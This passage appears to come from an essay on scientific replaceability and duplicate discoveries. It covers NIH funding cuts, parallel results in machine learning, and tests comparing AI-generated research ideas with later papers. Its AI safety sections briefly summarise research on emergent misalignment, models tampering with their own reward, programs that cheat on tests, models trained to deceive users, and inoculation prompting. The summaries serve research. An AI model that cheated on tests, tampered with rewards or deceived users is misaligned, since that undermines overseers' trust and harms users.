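The main result, that more than half of the drugs had a link to at-risk research, is less striking than it sounds because patents cite many papers. If 40% of NIH-funded papers came from at-risk grants and a drug's patents cited four NIH-funded papers at random, there would be an 87% chance that at least one was at risk. Among the drugs whose patents cited any NIH research, the actual share was 86%. The economists also applied a stricter test, which required at least a quarter of a patent's citations to be to at-risk research. According to MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines*, 65 drugs (12%) passed it.

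The 14 direct links are 35% of the 40, close to the 40% one would expect if reviewers' scores were unrelated to which grants led to drugs. The numbers are small, but they give no reason to think that a cut would mainly have removed research that was useless for medicine.

None of these links shows that a drug would not exist without the grant. The inventors may have cited a paper only as background, and the economists warn that a citation does not prove a drug depended on the research. The scientists might have done the work anyway with money from a charity or another grant. Another laboratory might have found the same thing, or a different finding might have led to a drug that worked as well. The counts also don't measure delay, since they would be the same whether the cut had delayed each drug by a month or prevented it altogether.

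But a cut of this size would also have removed some of the backups. Suppose two grants could each have produced the finding a drug needed. Cancelling only one of them would not have prevented the drug. If each grant had a 40% chance of being cut, the chance of losing both would be 16%. With three such grants, the chance of losing them all would be 6%, and with only one it would be 40%. Estimating how many drugs the cut would have prevented therefore requires knowing how many grants could have produced each finding, which patents don't record.

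The study also misses some of the harm because, as Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025) points out, it leaves out vaccines, gene therapies and medical devices, as well as research that led to a drug only through later studies. It also leaves out scientists who could not have done a doctorate or postdoctoral fellowship without the money. If training matters as much as it did in German mathematics, this could be the largest omission.

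### The American research cuts of 2025 and 2026

Congress rejected the proposed 40% cut and passed a small increase in February 2026, according to *Implications of year 1 Trump Administration policies for Americans' lung health*. But the NIH had already terminated 2,291 grants and withdrawn $2.45 billion, according to Oliveira, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups*. Legal action later reversed some or most of the terminations.

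The NIH spent its full budget in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, but on fewer projects. AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) shows that the number of awards fell in both years, including awards for training and career development. One reason is a new policy of paying for several years of a grant at once. The decline may be partly temporary, since a grant already paid in full takes nothing from later budgets. In the meantime, the NIH is funding fewer independent attempts with the same money, which makes each remaining group harder to replace.

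So far there is little sign that the federal funding cuts have lowered research output. *Science under Threat?* (2026) compared American economists who were more and less exposed to federal funding and found no significant difference in how many papers they wrote. American output did fall relative to other countries, but if anything it fell more among the less exposed. This is weak evidence about laboratory science, because economists can often work without a grant. Many papers that appeared in 2025 and 2026 must also have been under way before the cuts.

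Vacancies may be a better early sign. Michigan Public's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026) describes the empty Harvard laboratory of the biologist Sean Eddy, who thinks the loss of funding set his group back a decade. Eddy, who is 60, would like a younger computational biologist to take over, but doesn't expect that soon because Harvard has frozen hiring. After a star scientist's death, someone could usually move into the gap, but here, as in Göttingen, the university isn't hiring, even though a suitable successor may well exist.

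Young scientists have also become less willing to stay in academia or in the United States. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026), in *Before the Exodus?*, surveyed 916 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in American biomedical laboratories in March 2025. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than said they had felt that way six months earlier. The share likely to stay in the United States fell by 21 points. Only 8.3% of those invited gave complete answers, and people often don't act on such intentions, so the number who leave could be much smaller.

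When a biologist gives up research altogether, every country loses their work, but one who moves to a university abroad can continue the same research. Associated Press' *Meet the researchers leaving the US because of Trump's funding cuts* (2026) reports that foreign universities are recruiting Americans with offers of stable funding and academic freedom.

Some of the lost work can't be done later by anyone, such as a count of the fish in a river in 2026. An enzyme is different, because if one laboratory stops looking for it, another can still find it ten years later. In June 2026 the American Society of Naturalists' *2026 July Survey* (2026) collected answers from almost 1,000 people in ecology, evolution and marine science, who reported disruption to long-term monitoring as well as lost jobs and training.

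## Duplicated results in machine learning and AI safety

Machine learning researchers usually post a paper online as soon as they finish it, months before a conference publishes it. The posting dates show how far apart in time two similar papers appeared, and the papers often mention rivals. But early posting also leaves a rival only a few weeks to finish the same work before hearing about the first paper. The field's best-known duplicate discovery is older, from a time when its discoverers did not read each other's work.

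### Backpropagation

A neural network turns an input into an output using numbers called weights. To train it, researchers need to know how much its error would change if they changed each weight slightly. Backpropagation calculates this for every weight in a single backward pass through the network, which takes about as much computation as running the network once. Changing one weight at a time and rerunning the network would take a million extra runs for a network with a million weights.

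Suppose a network multiplies its input *x* by a weight *w*₁ to get *h*, then multiplies *h* by *w*₂ to get the output *y*. The right output is 5, and the error is (*y* − 5)². If *x* = 1, *w*₁ = 2 and *w*₂ = 3, then *h* = 2, *y* = 6 and the error is 1. We work backwards from the error, which rises at a rate of 2(*y* − 5) = 2 for each unit of *y*. Since *y* rises by *h* = 2 for each unit of *w*₂, the error's rate for *w*₂ is 2 × 2 = 4. Since *y* rises by *w*₂ × *x* = 3 for each unit of *w*₁, the rate for *w*₁ is 2 × 3 = 6. Both calculations use the same first step, and in a large network this sharing saves nearly all the computation.

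Jürgen Schmidhuber's overview *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) traces backpropagation to engineers in the early 1960s, who used a similar calculation to control multi-stage systems. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, described the efficient general version in his master's thesis, without mentioning neural networks. According to *Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019), he wanted to estimate the rounding errors in a computation.

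Paul Werbos discussed using the method for neural networks in 1974, and Schmidhuber identifies a 1981 paper by Werbos as the first to apply it to them. The thesis *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018) describes Werbos as building on Linnainmaa's work, which would mean that his work was not independent of Linnainmaa's. David Parker in the United States and Yann LeCun in France each described a version in 1985. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper that made the method popular. They showed that the layers between input and output learned useful representations of the data.

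The algorithm was easier to replace than the demonstration that it was worth using. Linnainmaa has the best claim to inventing its general form and Werbos to first using it in neural networks, but neither persuaded many people to train networks this way. If Linnainmaa had never written his thesis, neural network research would probably have developed in much the same way. If Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had not published, Parker's and LeCun's versions would still have existed, but researchers might have taken years longer to adopt them.

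The lag also depends on which contributions are compared. It is 16 years from Linnainmaa to the famous paper by Rumelhart's team, four from Werbos's application to Parker and LeCun, and one from their work to that paper. The long delays arose partly because the fields were separate. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) reports that machine learning researchers and specialists in computing derivatives were largely unaware of each other until very recently, and sometimes rediscovered each other's results.

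### Variational autoencoders and flow matching

A variational autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress data into short codes and to generate new data from random codes. During training it chooses each code at random, but backpropagation can't work through a random choice. Researchers solve this by drawing a random number *ε* that does not depend on the network's weights and calculating the code as *z* = *μ* + *σε*. The network outputs *μ* and *σ*, which backpropagation can adjust in the usual way.

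Diederik Kingma and Max Welling posted this solution in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* on 20 December 2013. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra posted the same solution 27 days later, under the name stochastic backpropagation. In a later version of their paper, Kingma and Welling say that the other team worked independently. This is unusually good evidence of independence, because Kingma and Welling had the most to gain from denying it. Without their paper, the method would have appeared about a month later.

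Three teams published the core of flow matching within 29 days. Flow matching trains a neural network to turn random noise into images gradually. In training, researchers pick a point on the straight line between some noise *x*₀ and a real image *x*₁, and teach the network to predict the direction from the noise to the image, *x*₁ − *x*₀. Xingchao Liu, Chengyue Gong and Qiang Liu posted their version, rectified flow, on 7 September 2022. Michael Albergo and Eric Vanden-Eijnden posted stochastic interpolants on 30 September, and Yaron Lipman and colleagues posted flow matching on 6 October.

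The papers share this core but add different things to it. For example, Liu's team found a way to straighten the paths so that the network needs fewer steps. If only one of the papers had existed, researchers would have had the basic training method but not all of these additions.

The teams probably got their results further apart in time than the dates suggest. All three submitted to the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which had a deadline of 28 September 2022. A team that has had a result since June and a team that finishes in September may both post their papers around the deadline.

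### Reasoning models after o1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a language model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI reported that the model's accuracy improved with more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and with more time to reason. But it did not publish its training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users.

The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed a similar model ten weeks later. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, both published reports on how they had trained their reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5. Both companies had rewarded the model mainly for correct final answers, without relying on a search through a tree of possible reasoning steps, which many outsiders had suspected was central to how o1 worked.

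Neither company could have copied the other's report, so the reports are good evidence that neither team was indispensable. They are much weaker evidence that OpenAI's work was replaceable, because both companies knew from o1 that the general approach worked. Knowing that an approach works makes it easier to justify spending money on it and to keep going when the first attempts fail.

Suppose a rival has a 20% chance a year of finding a method when nobody knows whether it works, and a 90% chance once another company has shown that it does. The demonstration cuts the rival's average wait from five years to just over one. Anyone who measured only how fast the rival caught up would greatly underestimate what the first company contributed.

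DeepSeek might have developed R1 without seeing o1, though. In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI's preview, it had published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1, and had already applied it to mathematics. If DeepSeek needed to see that the approach worked, o1 may have brought publication of the method forward by years, but if DeepSeek would have published the same report in January 2025 anyway, o1 made no difference to the timing. We can't tell from the dates which is true.

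### Near-simultaneous results in AI safety

AI safety researchers have published several pairs of similar results. The best-documented pair concerns sparse autoencoders, which are tools for working out what the numbers inside a language model represent. A single neuron often responds to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. This may be because the model represents more features than it has neurons, so each feature corresponds to a combination of neurons.

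A sparse autoencoder tries to describe the model's activity, *x*, using a few features from a long list. In the version used by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, the strengths of the features are *c* = ReLU(*Mx* + *b*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The reconstruction is *x̂* = *M*ᵀ*c*, and each row of *M* is one feature. Training adjusts *M* and *b* to minimise

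‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *α*‖*c*‖₁

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second is the sum of the strengths multiplied by a constant, *α*, and it pushes most of them to zero.

Cunningham and colleagues posted their paper on 15 September 2023, and Bricken's team at the AI company Anthropic published theirs 19 days later. Both found that the features were easier to interpret than single neurons. But in the model's MLP layers, many of the features from Cunningham's team never became active. Bricken and colleagues reduced this problem by resetting inactive features during training. They also used 8 billion data points, at least 160 times as many as Cunningham's team. Without the Anthropic paper, other researchers would still have had the basic method, but they would have had to work out how to deal with inactive features themselves.

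The teams shared a starting point and were in contact. In 2022 Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition*, which suggested this family of methods. That December, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim report on sparse autoencoders. Cunningham and colleagues, including Sharkey, built on that report and thanked Adam Jermyn of the Anthropic team for comments on a draft. Bricken and colleagues call the other project a "parallel investigation" and credit Sharkey's team with focusing on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still trying several approaches.

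Cunningham's paper would almost certainly have appeared without Anthropic's second paper, since his team had been posting partial results for months. It is less certain that Anthropic would have settled on sparse autoencoders as soon without Sharkey's report. Both projects grew out of *Toy Models of Superposition*, so they provide no evidence that anyone else would have done the same work as that paper.

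Activation steering is another close case. It changes a language model's behaviour by adding a vector to the model's internal activity while it runs. On 13 May 2023 Alex Turner and colleagues described how to get the vector by subtracting the model's activity on one prompt from its activity on a contrasting prompt, such as "Hate" from "Love". On 6 June Kenneth Li and colleagues posted *Inference-Time Intervention*, which shifts activity in a direction associated with true answers. This method raised one model's rate of truthful answers on a test from 32.5% to 65.1%.

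Li's team published 24 days after Turner's post, too soon to have started the work after reading it. But Nishant Subramani and colleagues had already extracted steering vectors from a language model in 2022, so neither team was the first to steer one this way. Andy Zou and colleagues published a broader set of methods in October 2023, and by then they could have read the earlier papers. Counting every 2023 steering paper as an independent discovery would therefore exaggerate the duplication.

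### Inoculation prompting

In October 2025, two teams published the same technique under the same name, inoculation prompting. Researchers use it when training data mixes useful behaviour with unwanted behaviour, such as writing programs that cheat on their tests. They add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and leave it out when they use the model. The model learns to behave that way mainly when asked.

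In one experiment in *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters. Adding the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training produced a model that answered in English but still often used capitals. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the technique in four other settings. They paid more attention to whether the models still learned the useful skill, and found that the models mostly did.

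Tan and colleagues date their paper 5 October, and Wichers and colleagues submitted theirs the next day. According to *Inoculation prompting*, a joint post about the two papers, the teams learned of each other too late for merging the projects to make sense, so they agreed to use a common name and publish together. The one-day gap therefore doesn't measure how close the race was. Anthropic, where some of Wichers's coauthors work, credits Tan's team with the name.

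Both teams could also build on the same earlier result. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code also gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. This did not happen when the training prompts asked for insecure code for educational purposes, which is already a form of inoculation prompting. Daniel Tan and his coauthor Niels Warncke had also worked on Betley's paper. The discovery was therefore probably much easier in October than it would have been a year earlier.

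A third paper applied the technique to reinforcement learning, and both teams describe it as concurrent. But three of its authors, Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Nevan Wichers, also worked on Wichers's paper, so it doesn't add another independent team.

The duplication revealed a disagreement. In the comments on the joint post, a member of Tan's team expected inoculation to work much less well on mixed data, because an instruction that described only half of the examples had failed in the team's tests. But a member of Wichers's team had found that it worked well on an equal mixture of honest and cheating programs. If only one paper had been published, readers might have assumed that its result applied generally.

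### What the dates can and cannot show

| Result | First publication | Later publication | Lag | Evidence on independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Linnainmaa, 1970 | Rumelhart's team, 1986 | 16 years | Separate fields; others published versions in between |
| Variational autoencoders | Kingma and Welling, 20 December 2013 | Rezende's team, 16 January 2014 | 27 days | Kingma and Welling say the work was independent |
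| Flow matching | Liu's team, 7 September 2022 | Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden, 30 September; Lipman's team, 6 October 2022 | 23 and 29 days | Short gaps; same conference deadline |
| Activation steering | Turner's team, 13 May 2023 | Li's team, 6 June 2023 | 24 days | Short gap; different methods; earlier work in 2022 |
| Sparse autoencoders | Cunningham and colleagues, 15 September 2023 | Bricken and colleagues, 4 October 2023 | 19 days | Common starting point; contact before publication |
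| Reasoning models | OpenAI's o1, 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, 20 January 2025 | 130 days | Both followers knew of o1 |
| Inoculation prompting | Tan and colleagues, 5 October 2025 | Wichers and colleagues, 6 October 2025 | 1 day | Separate projects; coordinated release |

Most of the recent lags are under a month, but missing results might typically take much longer to turn up. Suppose rivals hear of every new paper within two months and then stop working on the same thing. If they have a 50% chance a year of finding a given result, 11% of results will have a published duplicate, compared with fewer than 1% if they have a 5% chance. In both cases, the average lag between duplicates will be about a month, because nobody publishes a duplicate more than two months after the first paper.

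The share of results with a duplicate would tell these two cases apart, but this hand-picked table, like Merton's list, can't supply it.

### A search through ICLR submissions

A systematic search could in principle provide the missing denominator. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) looked for simultaneous discoveries among 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR from 2017 to 2025. It used the embedding method of Kim, Kojaku and Ahn to find pairs of papers from the same year that had led to similar research, then removed unsuitable pairs.

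| Condition added at each step | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Same year and very similar later research | 483,809 |
| No author in common | 482,850 |
| Both papers cited at least three times by other ICLR papers | 334 |
| Both papers assigned to a topic | 162 |
| Both papers on the same topic | 4 |

The four pairs contain at most eight papers, or 0.02% of the submissions. Huang concludes that simultaneous discoveries are about ten times rarer in AI than in physics. One suggested reason is that preprints spread ideas before the conference deadline, so researchers who might have duplicated a result cite it and build on it instead. If so, the count is low because ideas spread quickly in AI, and AI researchers may be no harder to replace than physicists.

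The low count may also come largely from the method. The citation requirement alone removed more than 99.9% of the pairs. Some filter was needed because the most similar pairs included rarely cited papers on unrelated subjects. But Huang counted only citations from other ICLR papers, and just 12,831 of the submissions had any. The filter would have excluded a real duplicate that was well cited elsewhere but not at ICLR.

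The search also could not find a pair if the two papers were published in different places. For example, Kingma and Welling presented the variational autoencoder at ICLR, but Rezende's team presented theirs at a different conference. Cunningham's paper on sparse autoencoders appeared at ICLR, while Anthropic published its own on its website.

Many papers that lost a race to publish may be missing too. ICLR rejected 24,900 of the submissions, and 71% of those never reappeared on a preprint server or in another indexed venue. Reviewers may have rejected some of them because another team had published the same idea first.

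Filtering by topic label removed more pairs. A third of the papers had no label, and the rest were split among 113 topics, so two versions of one discovery could easily get different labels. For example, a paper on flow matching might be labeled as work on flows or on image generation.

Huang then required that neither paper in a pair cite the other and that at least a fifth of the papers citing the less-cited one also cite its partner. The first condition excludes many acknowledged duplicates, because AI researchers often cite concurrent work when they revise a paper. It would exclude the two papers on inoculation prompting, which cite each other.

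The check also passes pairs that are probably not duplicates. Of the 162 pairs, 115 passed, although only four were on the same topic. Huang names only one same-topic pair as confirmed. It consists of a paper on which measurements matter when a robot fits objects together and a benchmark for safe control of robotic hands. Judging by their titles, neither would have replaced the other.

The search's count of four is probably far below the true number, judging by a rough check against flow matching. The three flow matching papers were all submitted to ICLR 2023, so they alone form three same-topic pairs. Either these are the three pairs that Huang does not name, and the search found no other plausible duplicate in nine years, or the search missed one of the clearest cases in the field.

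### Safety results with no known duplicate

Emergent misalignment is a good candidate for a singleton. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it then gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time. They report that they found the effect by accident. Later papers, such as *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), credit them with the demonstration and treat other teams' work as an extension of it.

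The closest known parallel came out the same month. Laurène Vaugrante and colleagues trained models to deceive users about chosen topics and found that the models also became more likely to produce hate speech and stereotypes. Tan and colleagues cite the two papers together as examples of training that had unwanted effects. The effects Vaugrante's team reported were less broad than those Betley's team found, but somebody might have followed them up if Betley's team had not published.

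Earlier researchers had also come close. In October 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that further training could make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats this as a different problem, because a model that obeys harmful requests does not necessarily give malicious answers to harmless questions. In June 2024 researchers at Anthropic found that models trained to exploit easy loopholes sometimes went on to tamper with their own reward.

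The effect is also easy to produce. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes it as robust across model families, sizes and training methods. Tan and colleagues produced it by training a model to express unpopular tastes in art and music, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Because the effect can be caused in so many ways, someone training models on odd data would probably have found it eventually.

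But they would also have had to ask the model unrelated questions and take the answers seriously. Nearly 17 months passed between Qi's paper and Betley's. If the chance of discovery had been 90% a year throughout, the probability of a wait that long would have been only about 4%, compared with 38% if the chance had been 50% a year. So a delay of a year or two without Betley's team is plausible, though a single case can't establish it.

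Acknowledgements and related-work sections are the best public places to look for parallel projects, but a team that abandoned its work after Betley's paper would have had little reason to mention it there. Another laboratory may have seen the same behaviour in 2024 and dismissed it as a training fault. The lack of a known duplicate is therefore weak evidence that nobody else was close.

Another candidate is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from another model's seemingly meaningless output. For instance, a model trained on lists of numbers from a model that prefers owls may come to prefer owls too. Betley, Anna Sztyber-Betley and Owain Evans worked on both this 2025 result and emergent misalignment. Other researchers might have made each discovery within a few years, but losing these three people could have delayed both.

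### Shared staff, forums and funders

AI safety researchers often know each other, so their duplicates are less independent than those of Seki and Bernoulli. Anthropic staff worked on one of the two sparse autoencoder papers and on Wichers's inoculation prompting paper. People from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, worked on the other sparse autoencoder paper, by Cunningham's team, and also on Wichers's. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy supported a member of Cunningham's team and funded Tan's work on inoculation prompting. Samuel Marks of Anthropic co-wrote Wichers's paper, and Tan and colleagues thank him for feedback and discussions.

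These links matter less for estimating what would have happened without a single author. If Tan's team had dropped its project, Wichers's team would presumably have continued, no matter who first suggested the idea to whom. The links matter much more for estimating what would have happened without MATS or Open Philanthropy, because losing either organization could have stopped both projects.

Two publications of the same result show that two teams had the skill to produce it, but both teams may have depended on the same source of money. Suppose two funded teams each have an independent 80% chance of finding a result. If their funding is secure, the chance that both fail is 4%. If both depend on one funder that has a 10% chance of withdrawing, and neither can continue without it, the chance rises to almost 14%.

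Online forums can increase or reduce duplication. Several researchers may start on the same problem after reading the same list of open problems, but if they post early results, as Sharkey's team did, others can join in or choose something else. The number of duplicates can therefore change from month to month even if the number of people who could do the work stays the same.

Private conversations can hide duplicates. If the two inoculation prompting teams had learned of each other a few months earlier, they might have merged their projects and published one paper. The technique would then look like a singleton, even though two groups had been working on it separately.

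## Tests of whether AI systems reach ideas that researchers later publish

To test whether an idea was "in the air", researchers can give a language model the literature up to a certain date, ask it for research ideas, and compare them with later papers. The model has had no contact with the later researchers, so if it proposes one of their ideas, the existing literature was enough to suggest it, and another reader of that literature could probably have thought of it too.

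These tests are only a partial experiment on replaceability, because a model's failure to reach an idea is much weaker evidence than a success. The model may have failed because the researchers had unpublished data, or because it is worse at research than their human rivals. The tests also compare proposals rather than findings. Betley's team found emergent misalignment by accident, so a proposal written beforehand would probably not have included it.

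### Ideas from 30 much-cited papers

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, ran such a test while studying software that checks whether AI-generated ideas are new. They chose 30 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference, and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 100 proposals from each abstract. For each paper, they collected earlier work (its references and the papers that cited it before a cutoff of March 2026) and later work (the papers that cited it afterwards). The cutoff was two months after Sonnet's training data ended.

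A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, listed the contributions in each proposal and compared them with the eight most similar earlier papers and, separately, with the eight most similar later ones. Liu and colleagues called a proposal "later-realized" if a later paper established at least one of its contributions and no earlier paper established any of them. Of the 3,000 proposals, 407 (14%) met this definition, and they came from 26 of the 30 starting papers.

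Human annotators checked 45 of these, including 20 that other automatic checks had flagged as doubtful. Each proposal had one annotator, who compared it with 20 earlier papers, and the annotators confirmed 28 of the 45 as new. After correcting for the extra doubtful cases, Liu and colleagues estimate that 60% of the later-realized proposals were new, or about 8% of all 3,000 proposals. The annotators did not check whether the later papers established the contributions, so that part of the label depends on a model's judgment.

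If people publish 8% of a set of ideas in about half a year, the annual rate is about 15%. That is far above the 2–3% that Clancy uses, but the two rates measure different things, because a proposal counts as published here if a later paper matches one of its contributions, even if nobody publishes the rest. Liu and colleagues also required at least 50 later papers to have cited each starting paper, which selects crowded topics. The 407 proposals may be variations on a much smaller number of ideas, since Sonnet wrote 100 from each abstract. Some researchers who wrote the later papers may also have asked a similar model for ideas, in which case the match was not independent.

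Other choices lower the count. The search missed any later paper that did not cite the starting paper, and a proposal failed if any of its contributions was old.

A larger problem is that the test shows how many of the model's ideas researchers later published, but to judge how replaceable those researchers were, we need to know how many of their ideas the model reached. A model could propose hundreds of ideas that match later papers on a popular topic and still miss most of what the field published.

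### How strict the match is

The share of AI-generated ideas that match later papers depends heavily on the matching rule. Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, had a Llama model write 200 ideas using literature up to June 2023 and compared them with 27,589 papers from the next 30 months. An idea matched a paper if a program gave the two texts a similarity score of at least 0.96. By this rule, 81% of the ideas the model wrote after searching the literature matched a later paper, compared with 42% of those it wrote without searching. With a threshold of 0.93, nearly every idea matched. The model's training data ran to December 2023 and may have included some of the later papers.

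Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, used a language model to judge matches instead. They asked models for five forecasts in each of 52 machine learning topics, at 12 monthly cutoffs, and compared the forecasts with papers from roughly the following three months. The best method produced at least one match 95% of the time, and 55% of its individual forecasts matched. In a sample that a model had rated for vagueness, 41% of the vaguest group matched, compared with 21% of the most specific. In an earlier study of the same kind of matching, eight human annotators agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance.

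A forecast such as "researchers will make multi-step attacks on chatbots more efficient" could come true even if no particular paper were replaceable. These match rates are therefore better evidence that somebody will work on a topic than that somebody else would have written a given paper.

### Problems, motivations and approaches

*IdeaTaste*, by Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), checks whether each published paper has a matching AI proposal, which is more useful than checking whether each proposal has a matching paper. Six language models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science, using only papers from 2025 or earlier. The researchers compared these with papers from January to August 2026, summarising every proposal and paper under fixed headings, including its problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A model judged whether a 2026 paper agreed with any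 of the five most similar proposals under each heading. For a human baseline, the model compared the 2026 papers with one another in the same way.

The table shows the results for research on making machine learning systems more efficient, where each model wrote 300 proposals on assigned topics.

| 2026 papers compared with | Same problem | Same motivation | Same approach | Same research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
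| Other 2026 papers | 28% | 43% | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| Proposals by Llama 4 Scout | 10% | 20% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Proposals by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.8% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 0.04% |

The six models averaged 18% of the human level on a combined score that gives more weight to rarer kinds of agreement. The human papers had an advantage because there were 5,188 of them in this area. But when the researchers had two of the models write that many proposals, the models' scores levelled off well below the human score.

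One example concerns language models that use only a few of their parts, called experts, for each word. Loading these experts from slow memory takes time. In a 2026 paper, researchers retrained the component that chooses the experts so that it would reuse recent ones. One AI proposal was to do the same. Another proposal from the same AI model was to leave that component unchanged and predict which experts to load in advance. The second proposal counts as a miss when judged by approach, but it might work just as well for an engineer who only wants a faster system.

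The best AI systems might score higher, since most of the six models were small and cheap. But more capable models didn't always score higher. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six, matched more human ideas than any other, though human reviewers gave it the lowest ratings. Perhaps its proposals were vaguer, which would fit what Li, Tang and colleagues found.

Stronger models did much better when given the earlier papers that a new paper cites, which is a large hint. *Reconstruction* (Chen, Fei and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models these earlier papers and asked for five guesses at the new paper's main idea. Across 643 papers in six fields, between 3% and 15% of each model's guesses were correct, depending on the field. But the best model in each field had at least one correct guess among its five for about 55% of papers. Memorization probably doesn't explain most of this success, because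 the models also recovered ideas from papers published after their training data ended.

A paper's reference list reveals much about its idea, since the authors chose the references after they had the idea. If a paper applies a method from physics to a problem in biology, the list includes sources on both. The result suggests that for about half of these papers, the last step was fairly easy for anyone who had gathered the right sources, but it doesn't show how likely anyone else was to gather them.

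Combining four companies' models raised the share of correct guesses from 15% to 36%, but the share of papers with at least one correct guess rose only from 55% to 57%. The extra correct guesses were mostly for papers that a single model could already guess. We would expect this if some ideas are easy to reach from their sources and others are hard, as in the mixture of crowded and quiet problems.

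### AI researchers and the rediscovery rate

AI systems can also do the research themselves, which changes how long a missing result stays missing. The change should be largest for precisely stated problems with checkable answers, such as whether a conjecture is true, because people can run a model many times and keep the attempt that works. They may need much less specialist training than before, so λ, the expected number of finders, can rise even if no new specialists enter the field.

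Researchers who use the same model can produce duplicate results, as a mathematical case from July 2026 shows. Hall reports in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that an MIT doctoral student and two University of California cryptographers used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in different ways on the same problem. Each proof would have existed without the other team, but without the model there might have been neither. Similarly, three proofs about Moufang loops depended on one earlier classification.

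A new model can also sharply increase the rediscovery rate. If a result has a 3% chance of being found each year, the chance that it is still undiscovered after five years is 86%. If a model released after two years raises the yearly chance to 60%, the five-year figure falls to 6%. For problems of this kind, the long waits in the historical record are now a poor guide to how long rediscovery would take.

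The evidence on less tidy research is more mixed. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents produced more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security) reported that the company had an automated "research intern" that carried out well-defined tasks under human direction. People still choose most of the questions, so the extra output doesn't necessarily mean that the agents would have thought of the same research.

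If AI systems stay better at carrying out well-defined tasks than at choosing questions, they will raise rediscovery rates more for answers to known questions than for new questions. Someone who proves a well-known conjecture may now be only months ahead of somebody else's model. Researchers who notice questions that nobody had asked may be about as hard to replace as before, but this may not last. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI is working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and such a system might choose its own questions.

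### When many researchers use the same models

AI could raise the number of duplicates and still leave many ideas undiscovered. Suppose 100 groups each try the same 1,000 problems, and 2% of attempts succeed. If success is independent and equally likely on every problem, the groups solve about 870 problems, 69% of them more than once. Now suppose that all the groups use one model, which succeeds in 20% of attempts on 100 of the problems and never on the rest. The average success rate is still 2%, but the groups solve only 100 problems, each about 20 times.

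Language models favour certain kinds of ideas more than human researchers do. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) took 11,683 published papers and had nine models generate ideas from the earlier work that had probably inspired each paper. Between 47% and 64% of each model's ideas started from the need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Between 22% and 39% used synthesis of existing approaches as the main method, compared with 5% of the human ideas. These results show that models concentrate on certain types of idea, but not that they repeat the same ideas, since two ideas of the same type can still be quite different.

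The amount of repetition also depends on the instructions. In *IdeaTaste*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 33% for the diversity of its ideas on efficient machine learning when it chose its own topics. When the researchers assigned topics and let later agents read earlier proposals, it scored 83%, close to the 85% for human papers. But its score for matching the ideas that people later published barely changed, from 0.92% to 0.94%.

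Many AI research systems discard ideas that a model judges to be old, which may further narrow the range of ideas they produce. Liu and colleagues tested such checks on the 28 later-realized proposals that annotators had confirmed as new. One check rejected 24 of them, and another rejected none.

The proposals that nobody has published could be overlooked opportunities or bad ideas. Zhong and colleagues had 11 reviewers score 192 papers and proposals without telling them which were which. On a scale of 0 to 100, the AI proposals that matched no paper averaged 47 for expected success, and those that matched one averaged 54. The researchers conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions. But the two groups' overall ratings were almost the same, at 38 and 39, and reviewers can misjudge an unfamiliar idea, as Nägeli apparently did with Mendel's. A better test would be to carry out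 a random sample of the unmatched proposals and see how many work.

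## Which contributions are duplicated most often

Researchers duplicate some kinds of work far more often than others, so an average rediscovery rate is a poor guide to any single contribution. Much of the difference probably comes from whether people can see the work's importance in advance, what type of contribution it is, how many researchers are working on the same problem, and how many people have the means to do the work.

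### Importance that researchers can foresee

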